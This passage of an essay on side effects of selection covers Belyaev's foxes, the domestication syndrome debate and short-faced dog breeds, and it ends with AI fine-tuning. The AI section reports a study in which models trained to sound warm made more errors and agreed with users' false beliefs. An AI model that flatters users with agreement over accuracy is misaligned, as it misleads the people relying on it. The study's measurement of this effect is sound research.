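| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |

The researchers let only the tamest foxes breed. Dugatkin says the tamest 10% became parents, and Trut writes that in later years at most 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females did. The researchers did not train the foxes and strictly limited their contact with people, so that they would not mistake the effects of a friendly upbringing for inherited tameness. They also swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos. From this work they estimated that inherited differences account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively a fox reacts to a person.

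If that figure is the heritability, the speed of the change is less surprising. Breeding from the best 10% gives a selection intensity of about 1.76, so by the breeder's equation the average should move by 1.76 × 0.35 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations a generation, or about six in ten generations. The real response would slow as selection used up some of the variation, but it wouldn't require new mutations.

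Belyaev therefore got the trait he selected for, though in a fairly specific form. Trut describes elite pups snarling fiercely at one another as they compete for a person's attention. The test scored behaviour towards people and, like Muir's criterion for hens, left out other kinds of aggression.

The researchers could compare the tame line with two other groups. One was ordinary farm foxes that nobody had deliberately selected for behaviour. The other was a line that they began breeding for aggression in 1970, choosing parents by how far away a person was when the fox turned hostile and how fiercely it reacted. Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, reported a breeding stock of about 300 tame and 150 aggressive foxes after more than 40 generations.

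### The other changes

New physical traits began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations. White patches came first, sometimes as a star on the face, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, Trut's team saw foxes with shorter legs, shorter tails and misaligned jaws.

Photographs of these animals can give the impression that the whole line came to look like dogs. In fact, most of the traits stayed rare. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, collected the published frequencies:

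| Trait | Tame line | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

By these figures, at least 79% of the tame foxes had neither white patches nor a curled tail. Floppy ears, perhaps the best-known result, were more common than in unselected foxes by only six foxes in 10,000. Researchers would need over 40,000 foxes in each group to distinguish that difference from chance at the usual threshold, and the whole experiment had bred about 45,000 by 1999. Many of the floppy ears counted in the table may also have stood up before the fox was adult.

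The hormonal changes were much larger. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of corticosteroids (stress hormones from the adrenal glands) was slightly more than half that of the control foxes, and by generation 28 to 30 it had halved again. The tame foxes also had more serotonin, which is thought to inhibit aggression, in their brains.

Tame pups opened their eyes a day earlier than other farm foxes and responded to sounds two days earlier. They first showed fear of unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later, rather than at six weeks, which gave them longer to get used to people.

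These changes may not be side effects. A fox with a weak stress response is probably less afraid of a hand in its cage, so selection may have made the foxes tame partly by lowering their stress hormones. The same doubt applies to curled tails. Foxes raise their tails when excited, as Lord and colleagues point out, and a fox excited to see people may hold its tail up whenever a researcher is there to record it.

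Reproduction changed less than Belyaev had hoped. Wild foxes mate once a year, and fur farmers had tried for decades to get a second litter. The tame foxes matured about a month early, and some females mated outside the normal season, a few of them twice in a year. In 40 years, no pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood. Trut also reports that litters were larger by one pup on average, but Lord and colleagues cite later work that found no increase in fertility.

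This change may also follow directly from tameness, because chronic stress suppresses breeding in captive animals. In an early study by Belyaev and Trut, the less fearful foxes bred earlier in the season, and a fox that became more fearful with age no longer bred early.

### Why tameness might bring white patches

Belyaev's explanation relied on the genes that control hormones and the nervous system. These genes affect how an animal behaves towards people, but they also help regulate the timing of its development, so selecting for behaviour would disturb the timing of many other processes. For instance, newborn foxes have floppy ears, and a delay in development might leave an adult with them.

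Trut's best example is a gene that Belyaev named Star. In a fox embryo, the precursors of pigment cells start moving towards the skin around days 28 to 31. If the fox has even one copy of the Star variant, these cells reach some areas about two days late. Many of them may then die, leaving a white patch. This shows how a small delay can produce a visible trait, but not that the delay is related to tameness.

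In 2014, Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed a more specific link, the neural crest hypothesis. Neural crest cells appear early in an embryo, along the top edge of the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. They then migrate through the body and, as *WBSCR Locus* explains, give rise to many tissues, including bones of the skull and part of the adrenal glands. They also form pigment cells and some cartilage. On this hypothesis, selection for tameness favours animals with fewer or less active neural crest cells, because their adrenal glands are smaller and they react less to stress. The same shortage leaves patches of skin without pigment, weakens the cartilage in the ears and shortens the jaw.

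The hypothesis offers a single explanation for traits that otherwise seem unrelated, and it can be tested. In *The domestication of the wolf larynx*, Hansen, Grunstra and colleagues (2025) use it to predict that domesticated animals should have reduced neural crest structures throughout the body, including ones no breeder ever looked at.

But direct evidence is scarce. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* summarises the objections of Johnsson and colleagues, who note that domesticated species differ widely in which traits they have, and that many of the common traits do not seem to depend on the neural crest. They also found little evidence that the same genes cause both tameness and the physical changes.

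Some researchers have recently looked for the syndrome in animals that nobody has bred. Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, used photographs from the public and found shorter snouts in urban raccoons than in rural ones. They consider this relevant to the neural crest hypothesis. But snout length is only one trait, and diet or local ancestry could also affect it, so the link to tameness remains a guess.

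*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the shared traits to changes in how animals reproduce once people control their lives, rather than to tameness. According to Scimex's *How Fido became man’s best friend*, the factors include weaker competition between males and changes in the stress on mothers. This account might explain why captive animals differ from wild ones. It is less able to explain differences between the tame and unselected foxes, because both lived in cages and people arranged the matings of both.

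### The Canadian fur farms

In 2015, the biologist Raymond Coppinger visited a fox museum on Prince Edward Island, Canada, and saw old photographs of spotted farm foxes that looked just like Belyaev's, according to The New York Times' *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* (2019). His former student Kathryn Lord and her colleagues then traced the origins of Belyaev's foxes in Novosibirsk.

Fox farming on the island began in the 1880s. The breeders selected mainly for fur, and some of them deliberately bred foxes with white spots. The business became extremely profitable, and by 1913 a breeding pair sold for 30,000 Canadian dollars. In 1928 a promoter named Leo Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fur farms in Russia.

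Lord and colleagues found several of Belyaev's "new" traits in the island's records. One photograph shows an adult fox with white patches and a floppy ear. On one farm in 1913, the breeding season lasted from 12 March to 4 June, and a 1922 report describes a female that bred twice in a season after losing her first litter. The foxes also seem to have been friendly. The New York Times quotes a 1921 trade magazine that describes Frank taking two of them to a dance, where girls did the foxtrot with the foxes around their necks.

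The Canadian origin is no longer in serious doubt. Rando, Alexander and colleagues, including Trut, examined mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring, in 369 foxes from ten farm populations (*Missing history of a modern domesticate*, 2024). Every lineage was North American, and most were consistent with eastern Canada.

Belyaev never claimed to have started with wild foxes, though he added to the confusion by calling his unselected foxes "wild controls". Even Dugatkin, who wrote a book with Trut, describes the founders as "what amounted to a population of wild foxes". Because the founders were not wild, the experiment cannot show what happens when people first tame a wild species.

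The old photographs refute the popular story that white patches and floppy ears appeared from nowhere. The history is weaker evidence against a correlated response, because selection normally works on variants that a population already contains. A trait present in Canadian foxes in 1920 could still become more common in Siberia because people selected for tameness.

Lord and colleagues therefore set three conditions for including a trait in the syndrome. It must appear, or quickly become more common, when selection for tameness starts. It must be significantly more common in the selected population. And within that population, the tamer animals must be more likely to have it. None of the fox traits met all three, often because nobody had published the necessary data. In particular, they found no published figures on whether the tamer foxes within the line were more likely to have white patches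 or curled tails.

They also reviewed seven other domesticated mammals: dogs, cats, goats, pigs, rabbits, rats and mice. No species met all three conditions. Many of the supposed traits of domestication occur only in modern breeds, which people created long after domestication. Only cats and dogs have been shown to have white patches more often than their wild relatives. In ten publications that defined the syndrome, no trait appeared on every list.

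### The replies

Marcelo Sánchez-Villagra, a palaeobiologist in Zurich, told The New York Times that the paper settled the case against a universal set of traits. Wilkins called the paper "deeply flawed" and argued that a syndrome can involve somewhat different traits in different species. His argument is reasonable, since patients with the same medical syndrome also differ. But the claim that a syndrome exists is hard to refute if any of its traits may be missing, and resource allocation theory had the same weakness in broilers.

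Trut's group wrote a reply, and the geneticist Anna Kukekova, who works with Trut, defended the experiment in the newspaper. She said that old photographs of friendly foxes were not scientific evidence, and that there was no evidence that the Canadian foxes sought out people as Belyaev's did. Kukekova (2012) had written that farm foxes mostly remained fearful or aggressive towards people after more than a century in captivity. *Human Social Evolution* describes most of Belyaev's founders as aggressive, fearful or both, and a few as calmer and more curious.

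Kukekova has the stronger case on this point. A fox that lets people carry it to a dance may just have been handled a lot, whereas the elite pups sought out people after very little handling. But Lord and colleagues disputed the claims about which other traits came with tameness, not that selection changed the foxes' behaviour, so defending the tameness doesn't answer their objection.

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder also objected. In the title of her letter, *Straw Foxes* (Zeder, 2020), she accused Lord and colleagues of attacking a straw man. They answered both her and Trut's group in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, and in its subtitle they called the syndrome "an attractive hypothesis in need of evidence".

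Wright and colleagues took a middle position in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They accepted the points about the foxes' origins but thought the three conditions were too strict. They thought a small core of traits does recur, consisting of changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour, but agreed that there is little evidence for pleiotropy as the cause. Such a syndrome would still need explaining, and selection for tameness would be only one possible explanation.

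Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, replied that even this smaller core depends on poor comparisons. Researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which themselves descend from early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. Dogs of average size did not show the supposed reduction in brain size. Lord, Larson and Karlsson also asked how much two populations would differ after a similar period apart without domestication. Without that baseline, a list of differences cannot show that domestication caused them.

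This argument about other species matters less for the foxes than it may seem, because tameness and white patches could be genetically correlated in foxes even if they aren't in goats or pigs. A pattern across twenty species also would not prove that such a correlation caused the changes in this one line of foxes.

### Correlated response or chance?

Trut considered inbreeding as an alternative explanation and rejected it. Inbreeding brings out recessive traits, which require the same variant from both parents. Her team had avoided mating relatives and kept the inbreeding coefficient between 0.02 and 0.07. The coefficient is the probability that a fox's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. Trut concluded that any fox with a new trait had only a 2 to 7% chance of having acquired it through inbreeding.

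That conclusion is wrong for rare recessive traits. If 1% of the copies of a gene are a recessive variant and the inbreeding coefficient is 0.05, the share of foxes that show the trait through inbreeding is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000. The share that inherit two unrelated copies is 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. Inbreeding would then account for about five in six of the affected foxes, even though it is uncommon in the population. It could easily produce some of the traits that Trut saw in a few foxes per 10,000.

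Her other argument is better. Some of the new traits, including the white patches, are not recessive. One copy of Star is enough to delay the pigment cells, so inbreeding cannot explain why the patches reached 12%.

Chance is a more serious alternative explanation. A founder effect occurs when the few animals that start a population happen to carry some genetic variants more often than the population they came from. Genetic drift is the random change in how common variants are that follows, as some animals happen to leave more offspring than others. The foxes went through at least three founding events: on Prince Edward Island, in the shipments to Russia, and in Belyaev's choice of 130 animals. Johnson and colleagues estimate the effective size of the tame population at about 82, meaning that it loses variation to drift as fast as an idealised population of 82 animals would.

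Lord and colleagues conclude that chance alone could explain even large differences between the tame and unselected foxes. For white patches, this is possible but fairly unlikely. Drift does not change a variant's average frequency across populations, because losses in some balance gains in others. A rise from 1% to 12% can therefore happen by drift in at most about one population in twelve. If it happened more often, the average would rise above 1% even if the variant died out everywhere else. This limit assumes that white patches were originally about as common as they are in the unselected foxes.

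Trut says that Belyaev's hypothesis predicted the spread of Star, so white patches were also not a trait picked out afterwards because it had changed. The prediction makes coincidence less likely, but Lord and colleagues raise another problem with it. The people scoring the foxes knew which traits the theory predicted and could see the white patches while they judged tameness. A slight unconscious preference for spotted pups could have raised the frequency of spots directly.

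Strong selection in a single line can also spread traits by chance. If only one male in twenty breeds, a very tame male that happens to have a white patch can father a large part of the next generation. Both traits then spread together, although neither causes the other. Selection for tameness would have made white patches more common, but a second experiment with different founders might produce foxes with some other marking.

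Researchers could separate these explanations by starting several replicate lines from different founders, selecting each for tameness in the same way, and keeping unselected lines of the same size. Drift, or a few males happening to father many offspring, would make different traits more common in different lines, whereas a true genetic correlation would tend to change the same trait in the same direction in all of them. *Combined change of behavioral traits for domestication and gene‐networks in mice* uses a small version of this design, with two lines selected for approaching a human hand and two unselected lines.

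Belyaev had only one tame line. The line bred for aggression partly makes up for the lack of replicate tame lines, since white patches should become rarer or stay rare there if they are genetically correlated with tameness. But with only two lines, a difference between them could be due to chance. Replicating the fox experiment would also be very expensive. Trut's team had to cut its herd from 700 to 100 in the 1990s because it could not pay for feed.

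### Crosses and DNA

Crossing the lines is an easier test, and Kukekova and her colleagues have already bred the necessary animals. They mated tame foxes with aggressive ones and then mated the offspring with each other, producing 536 grandchildren in which the genes of the two lines are reshuffled. If a single gene causes both tameness and white patches, the grandchildren with white patches should still be tamer than the others. If the traits depend on separate genes that spread together, the association should mostly disappear, unless the genes are close together on a chromosome.

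The researchers filmed the grandchildren and scored 98 aspects of their behaviour. They found several regions of the genome that influence this behaviour, so tameness depends on many genes. Lord and colleagues note that these mapping studies did not test whether white patches go with tameness. Researchers did test this with a similar cross in rats selected for tameness, and the white spots were not inherited together with the calmer behaviour, which counts against a shared cause, at least in rats.

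Johnson and colleagues compared the DNA of the two lines directly, examining about 48,000 variable points in the genomes of 20 tame and 20 aggressive foxes. The lines differed significantly at 68 of these points, spread over 12 chromosomes. Three of the 68 lay in a region that the crosses had already linked to behaviour. Agreement between the two methods is much better evidence than either alone, because drift would also have separated the lines at many points after 40 generations.

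One of the other regions contains *EDNRB*, a gene that pigment cells from the neural crest need. Damage to it causes white patches in mice. This is consistent with the neural crest hypothesis, but the regions also contain other genes, and a difference between the lines does not show that *EDNRB* affects tameness or that selection caused the difference.

In 2018, Kukekova and colleagues published the full fox genome and drew attention to *SorCS1*, a gene that helps regulate communication between nerve cells, according to Cosmos' *Foxy researchers identify gene for tameness*. Dugatkin describes another study from that year, which found more than a hundred genes whose activity in the front of the brain differed between tame and aggressive foxes. Some of these genes are involved in the response to serotonin. *Fear and Foxes* discusses pituitary gland research suggesting that tame foxes release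 less ACTH, the hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands.

These results explain a good deal about how selection changed the foxes' behaviour, but much less about how it changed the coat, ears and tail. The direct test would be to record white patches in a cross like Kukekova's and check whether the foxes that inherit them are also tamer. A weak association would not rule out a genetic link, since the genetic correlation can be stronger than the observable one, as it was for milk and fertility in Holsteins. Researchers would need to trace the Star variant and see whether the foxes that carry it are less afraid of people.

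## Dogs: friendliness achieved, and health problems in short-faced breeds

Dogs, like Belyaev's foxes, are much friendlier to people than their wild relatives, but nobody recorded the change as it happened. Morrill, Hekman and colleagues (2022) write in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* that prehistoric wolves probably adapted to living on human refuse more than 10,000 years ago. Wolves that tolerated being near people would have eaten better, so natural selection alone could have made wolves tamer. People may have helped by feeding the animals they liked, but there is little evidence that anyone bred dogs intentionally before about 2,000 years ago.

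Until the 19th century, people selected dogs mainly for work such as hunting, guarding and herding. The modern breed, with its ideal appearance and pure pedigree, is a Victorian invention less than 160 years old, or roughly 50 to 80 dog generations. Deliberate breeding therefore explains only part of dogs' friendliness, but it is the main cause of the very flat faces of some modern breeds.

### Dogs and hand-raised wolves

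Pet dogs usually grow up with people, so comparing them with wild wolves can't separate the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. Researchers avoid this problem by raising wolf pups by hand. In a Budapest project, each pup spent its first two to four months in the home of its own foster parent.

Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, tested whether dogs and wolves would choose the object a person pointed at. The wolves took longer than the dogs to make eye contact with the person and struggled more with their handler, and the wolf pups bit her more. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* lists several studies in which dogs looked at people more than wolves of the same age did. In one of them, the wolves had grown up with much more human contact than the dogs. The difference may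 come partly from persistence, since a wolf that keeps working on an unsolvable puzzle has less time to look at people.

The evidence on attachment is more mixed. At 16 weeks, dog puppies greeted their owner differently from a stranger, but hand-raised wolves did not, according to *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity*. Another team found that wolf pups aged three to seven weeks could tell their carer from a stranger. Domestication may have prolonged an ability that wolves have only when very young.

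Wolves are also not difficult in every situation. In *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*, they accepted a muzzle as easily as dogs did and struggled for about as long when someone brushed them. The clear difference came when experimenters asked the animals to fetch a paper ball. No dogs became aggressive over it, but some wolves did, probably because they wanted to keep it.

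Dogs seem to inherit much of their tolerance of people, since wolves given a similar or even more favourable upbringing did not behave the same way. These experiments can't show how much of the difference is due to deliberate breeding.

### What breed explains about behaviour

Morrill and colleagues investigated whether breeds differ in behaviour as much as their reputations suggest. They surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, about half of them purebred, and sequenced the DNA of 2,155. They derived eight behavioural factors from the answers, including sociability with people and "biddability", how readily a dog responds to direction. Breed explained about 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs.

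If breed explains 9% of the variance, the standard deviation of breed averages is 0.3 times the standard deviation of individual dogs, because 0.3² is 0.09. A breed whose average is two of these smaller standard deviations above the mean is unusually high-scoring. But if scores are normally distributed, a random dog of that breed would outscore a random dog from the whole population only about two times in three.

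Breed explained only 9% of the variation in behaviour, but genes explained more. Most of the traits had a heritability above 25%, so dogs of the same breed must differ genetically too. The 9% figure also doesn't measure how much dogs have changed since they were wolves. If selection had made every breed friendlier by the same amount, breed would explain none of the variation in friendliness, however large the change.

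The finding is evidence against the idea that Victorian breeders created a distinct temperament for each breed. Regions of the genome associated with appearance differ unusually strongly between breeds, but those associated with behaviour do not. Owners of purebred dogs may answer questions about their dogs according to the breed's reputation, so mixed-breed dogs provide a further check. Border Collie ancestry made mixed-breed dogs slightly more responsive to human direction, but Labrador ancestry had no significant effect on sociability with people.

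*Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding, Predation, Temperament* cites much higher figures for heritability among breeds, with an average of 0.51 for 14 behavioural traits and 0.68 for aggression towards strangers. These figures describe differences between breeds, which can be largely genetic yet small compared with differences between individuals. Recent selection within a breed may also matter. *Differences in Trait Impulsivity Indicate Diversification of Dog Breeds* compared 716 Border Collies with 445 Labradors and found that show and working lines differed more in impulsivity than the two breeds did, although the effects were small.

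### Where friendliness is unreliable

Aggression is hard to predict from a pedigree. Knowing a dog's breed barely helped predict how easily something frightening or uncomfortable would provoke it. *Genetic testing of dogs predicts problem behaviors in clinical and nonclinical samples* suggests that many genetic variants may affect behaviour only when something in the environment triggers them. Bhowmik, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Heritability and Genome-Wide Association Study of Dog Behavioral Phenotypes*, tested 615 dogs from commercial breeders for fear, and likewise treat behaviour as a product of both genes and environment. A breeder can choose calm parents and still produce a puppy that becomes fearful in a bad home.

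Friendliness also depends on early experience. A puppy that meets few people in its first months often remains afraid of them, so dogs are better described as inheriting a readiness to become attached to people. The comparisons with wolves don't show this dependence, because the researchers gave both the wolves and the dogs plenty of human contact.

Distress at being left alone could be a side effect of the attachment that people wanted, but the evidence is thin. *A solution right under our nose?* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) compared Pugs with two crossbreeds, "Jugs" (Pug and Jack Russell Terrier) and "Puggles" (Pug and Beagle). Pugs and Jugs were more attached and attention-seeking than Puggles, but separation anxiety did not differ significantly. With only about 50 dogs of each kind, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

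### How a short face obstructs breathing

Breeders selected Pugs, Bulldogs and French Bulldogs for a short muzzle, which gives an adult dog the flat face of an infant. The soft tissue inside the head did not shrink to match. *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* (Packer, Hendricks and colleagues, 2015) explains that the soft palate, tongue and tonsils crowd the throat, while the scrolls of bone inside the nose keep growing until they touch and block the air. The nostrils are also often too narrow. The dog has to suck harder to breathe, and over time the suction can make the larynx collapse.

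Vets call the result brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome. Affected dogs snore, overheat and tire quickly, and some regurgitate food or stop breathing in their sleep. Excitement or hot weather can kill the worst affected. Much of this harm follows physically from the trait breeders wanted, unlike a side effect caused by a separate gene nearby on the chromosome.

Packer and colleagues measured the risk using the craniofacial ratio, the length of the muzzle divided by the length of the skull behind it. Among 700 dogs at a veterinary hospital, more than 80% of those with a ratio below 0.1 had the syndrome, and none with a ratio of 0.5 or more did. The table shows some of the breeds.

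| Breed | Dogs | Median ratio | Share with the syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pug | 32 | 0.08 | 88% |
| French Bulldog | 13 | 0.19 | 70% |
| Shih Tzu | 13 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Bulldog | 16 | 0.22 | 63% |
| Cavalier King Charles Spaniel | 26 | 0.39 | 4% |
| Staffordshire Bull Terrier | 16 | 0.50 | 6% |

Half of the hospital diagnoses relied partly on narrow nostrils, which are common in short-faced dogs anyway, so the link with muzzle length could be exaggerated. But Packer and colleagues then studied a second group of 154 short-faced dogs, mostly from breeders. A vet examined these dogs before and after a walk. The two groups gave almost identical results. For a dog of unspecified breed with a 20-centimetre neck, the estimated risk at a ratio of 0.1 was 69% in the first group and 68% in the second. At a ratio of 0.2, it was 31% and 32%.

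*Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)* later examined larger numbers of Pugs, Bulldogs and French Bulldogs, but found that the ratio was only weakly associated with BOAS, and in only one of the three breeds. Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, tested 898 dogs of 14 other breeds, and the ratio explained only about 16% of the variation in whether a dog had any abnormal breathing noise. King Charles Spaniels had an average ratio of just 0.05, yet about 40% of them breathed normally, compared with 11% of Pekingese.

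Despite these results, a short face may still be the main reason Pugs breathe worse than Beagles. Nearly every Pug has a very short muzzle, so muzzle length cannot explain much of the difference in breathing between one Pug and another. The 9% figure for behaviour has the same limitation. The newer studies do show that measuring a dog's face is a poor way to choose the healthiest parents within a flat-faced breed.

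### Why the harm persisted

People can hear a Pug struggling to breathe, and surgeons were already operating on affected dogs in the 1940s, so ignorance only partly explains the problem. Like lameness in broilers, it is a harm that people have known about and tolerated.

Show standards rewarded short faces directly. When Packer and colleagues compared breed standards, the American Kennel Club's specified an "extremely short" face for the Bulldog. The British standards, revised in 2009 to discourage exaggeration, specified "relatively short". In a Swedish survey that Youens and colleagues cite, show judges considered it essential to follow the standard even when this harmed dogs' health.

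Show judges cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most of these dogs now come from outside the show world. Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026) found in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits* that about 95% of recent registered French Bulldogs in Britain had no parent or grandparent with a show success, and 56% had colours that the breed standard does not recognise. Rewriting the standard will have little effect on breeders who ignore it. It has specified "well-opened nostrils" since the early 1990s, yet only 6% of the French Bulldogs tested had open nostrils.

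Those breeders respond to buyers. According to surveys, people choose short-faced dogs mainly for their appearance, and nearly one in six British dogs is now short-faced. Many owners consider snoring and breathlessness normal for the breed, and often choose the same breed again. This demand leads breeders to keep selecting for appearance, even though most buyers presumably also want a healthy dog.

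Late diagnosis makes this worse. Buyers typically get a puppy at two or three months old, but vets usually diagnose the syndrome by the age of three or four. In Youens and colleagues' sample, owners paid a median of £1,075 for a Pug, compared with £500 for a Jug and £600 for a Puggle. They then spent about £42 a month on vets for the Pug and about £10 for either cross. Breeders receive the higher price for Pugs, but owners pay the later vet bills and the dogs suffer.

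Closed pedigrees limit what a well-meaning breeder can do. Some of the gene variants that shorten the skull are nearly universal in the most extreme breeds, so breeders have little variation left to select from. Among the Japanese Chins that Packer and colleagues measured, the longest-muzzled dog had a ratio of 0.13 and still had a predicted risk of 83%. Holstein breeders could recover fertility because the useful variants still existed in the breed. Breeders who want a much longer muzzle may have to bring in dogs from another breed.

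### Breathing tests

Breeders can also select directly for healthy breathing. In a test that the Royal Kennel Club and the University of Cambridge introduced in 2019, an assessor listens to the dog's airway before and after three minutes of brisk exercise. The assessor then grades the dog from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 count as clinically unaffected and 2 and 3 as affected.

Ilska and colleagues analysed about 4,300 grades and estimated heritabilities of 0.21 in Bulldogs, 0.28 in Pugs and 0.45 in French Bulldogs. These are high enough for selection to work. Between 16% and 20% of the dogs in each breed were affected, compared with 51% to 64% in an earlier study. Some of this decrease may be real, but testing is voluntary, and owners of badly affected dogs have little reason to take part. Youens and colleagues found grade 2 or 3 in nearly half of the Pugs they tested.

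Excluding only the affected dogs from breeding would also bring slow improvement. In Bulldogs, it would leave about 81% of the tested dogs as possible parents, a selection intensity of only 0.33. With a heritability of 0.21, the breeder's equation predicts an improvement of 0.07 standard deviations per generation. If the grades reflect an underlying, normally distributed tendency, the affected share would fall from 18.9% to about 17% in one generation. In French Bulldogs, which have a higher heritability, it would fall from 15.6% to about 13%.

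This assumes that breeders test every parent, but in the first half of 2025, both parents had been tested in only 17.5% of registered Pug litters, 13.2% of Bulldog litters and 4.3% of French Bulldog litters. Since 2026, Crufts, Britain's leading dog show, has excluded dogs of these breeds with grade 2 or 3, but that gives breeders who don't show their dogs no incentive to test. Danish law requires the test for all breeding dogs of the three breeds and allows only those with grade 0 or 1 to breed. Unlike kennel club rules, a law also applies to breeders who don't register their dogs.

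### Crossing with longer-faced dogs

Crossing seems to work much faster. In Youens and colleagues' study, none of the 51 Pugs had grade 0 breathing, whereas 98 of the 99 crosses did. The average craniofacial ratio was 0.15 in Pugs, 0.38 in Jugs and 0.36 in Puggles. The crosses also had fewer eye and skin problems. Their owners felt about as close to their dogs as Pug owners did. The crosses did not differ significantly from Pugs in excitability, aggression or fearfulness.

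The researchers recruited owners largely through social media, and the vet who graded the dogs could see which were Pugs. Neither problem is likely to explain such a large difference. Later generations are a more serious uncertainty, because most of the crosses were first-generation. Their descendants will vary more, and some may inherit short faces again, so breeders would still have to select against them. Crossing can also combine the parents' weaknesses. Pugs and Beagles both tend to put on weight, and 38% of the Puggles were severely overweight.

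Buyers may resist, because a Puggle looks much less like a Pug. In 2020, the Netherlands tried to force the change by banning breeding from dogs with a ratio below 0.3. In Britain, proposed reforms would target harmful breeding practices without banning particular breeds, according to IBTimes UK's *Could Chihuahuas and Pugs Really Be Banned?* (2026).

### The Norwegian ruling

An animal protection society in Norway asked the courts to declare the breeding of English Bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles Spaniels illegal. The district court agreed on both breeds, but the appeal court allowed Bulldog breeding to continue. The Supreme Court of Norway upheld the appeal court's decision in *HR-2023-1901-A* (2023).

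Nearly all Cavaliers have a skull too small for the brain, and the appeal court had found that this causes serious symptoms in about 15% of them. The Supreme Court held that breeding Bulldogs breaks the law if it produces puppies with breathing grades of 2 or 3, and about 20% of tested Norwegian Bulldogs had those grades. It still permitted breeding under the Bulldog club's programme, which had recently excluded grade 2 dogs and restricts breeding from females that need caesareans. One judge dissented, arguing that the law's general wording was not meant to outlaw long-established breeds.

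The Norwegian Kennel Club said that the ruling would change nothing in practice for organised Bulldog breeding, because it already required the same health tests. The judges permitted the breeding but warned that they might decide differently if the new rules did not soon reduce severe breathing problems. They relied partly on falling rates in British tests, though they acknowledged that breeders probably bring their better dogs to be tested. In Norway, the share of dogs with grade 2 or 3 stayed at about 20% from 2019 to 2023.

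## Side effects measured when AI models are trained

Geneticists needed an unselected herd as a control to find out what selection had done to Holsteins. AI researchers can get a control far more easily by copying a model, training only the copy, and giving both versions the same tests. The extra training is usually fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a fairly small set of examples.

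### Warmth and accuracy

Many companies want their chatbots to sound friendly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether training a model to sound warmer also affects how often it is right. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the chatbots' 3,667 replies to sound like a close and supportive friend while keeping every fact. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

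The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests:

| Test | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. This is a large change, since the original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, probably for the worst combinations of model and question.

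The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when they stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. AI researchers call this tendency to agree with users, right or wrong, "sycophancy".

Fine-tuning can make a model worse overall, so the researchers checked for other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. Warm replies were somewhat shorter, but there was still an increase of 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

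In the most useful control, the researchers fine-tuned two of the five models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be terse and unemotional. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' errors. The researchers checked only a sample of 50 warm replies by hand, so GPT-4o may have blurred some facts when it made the replies warmer.

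This result is closer to a correlated response than the other AI cases are. Nobody rewarded mistakes, and the training replies were supposed to contain the same facts, yet accuracy fell as warmth rose. Geneticists often check for such a link by breeding one line for more of a trait and another for less, as with the chickens bred for high and low weight. The warm and cold models are roughly equivalent to those two lines.

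Part of the link between warmth and errors seems to have existed before the fine-tuning. When the researchers instructed two of the original models to be warm, without changing any weights, the models also made more errors, though less consistently than the fine-tuned models. The increase reached 14 points when users stated false beliefs. One plausible source is the human writing in the training data, because people often soften the truth for those they care about. Another is earlier training on human ratings, if the raters preferred warm answers to accurate ones.

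### What takes the place of a genetic correlation

A genetic correlation describes a whole population, and breeders can estimate it before they select anything. A model in training is a single set of weights, so it has no breeding values to correlate.

The nearest equivalent comes from the way gradient descent changes the weights. Let g_X be a list that gives, for every weight, how much behaviour X would increase if that weight rose slightly, and let g_Y be the same list for behaviour Y. A small training step that strengthens X changes the weights by η × g_X, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the two behaviours then change by

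X: η × |g_X|²

Y: η × |g_X| × |g_Y| × cos θ

Each list is treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. The lengths of the arrows are |g_X| and |g_Y|, and the angle between them is θ. The cosine of θ ranges from -1 to +1 and has much the same role as r_G in the formula for a correlated response.

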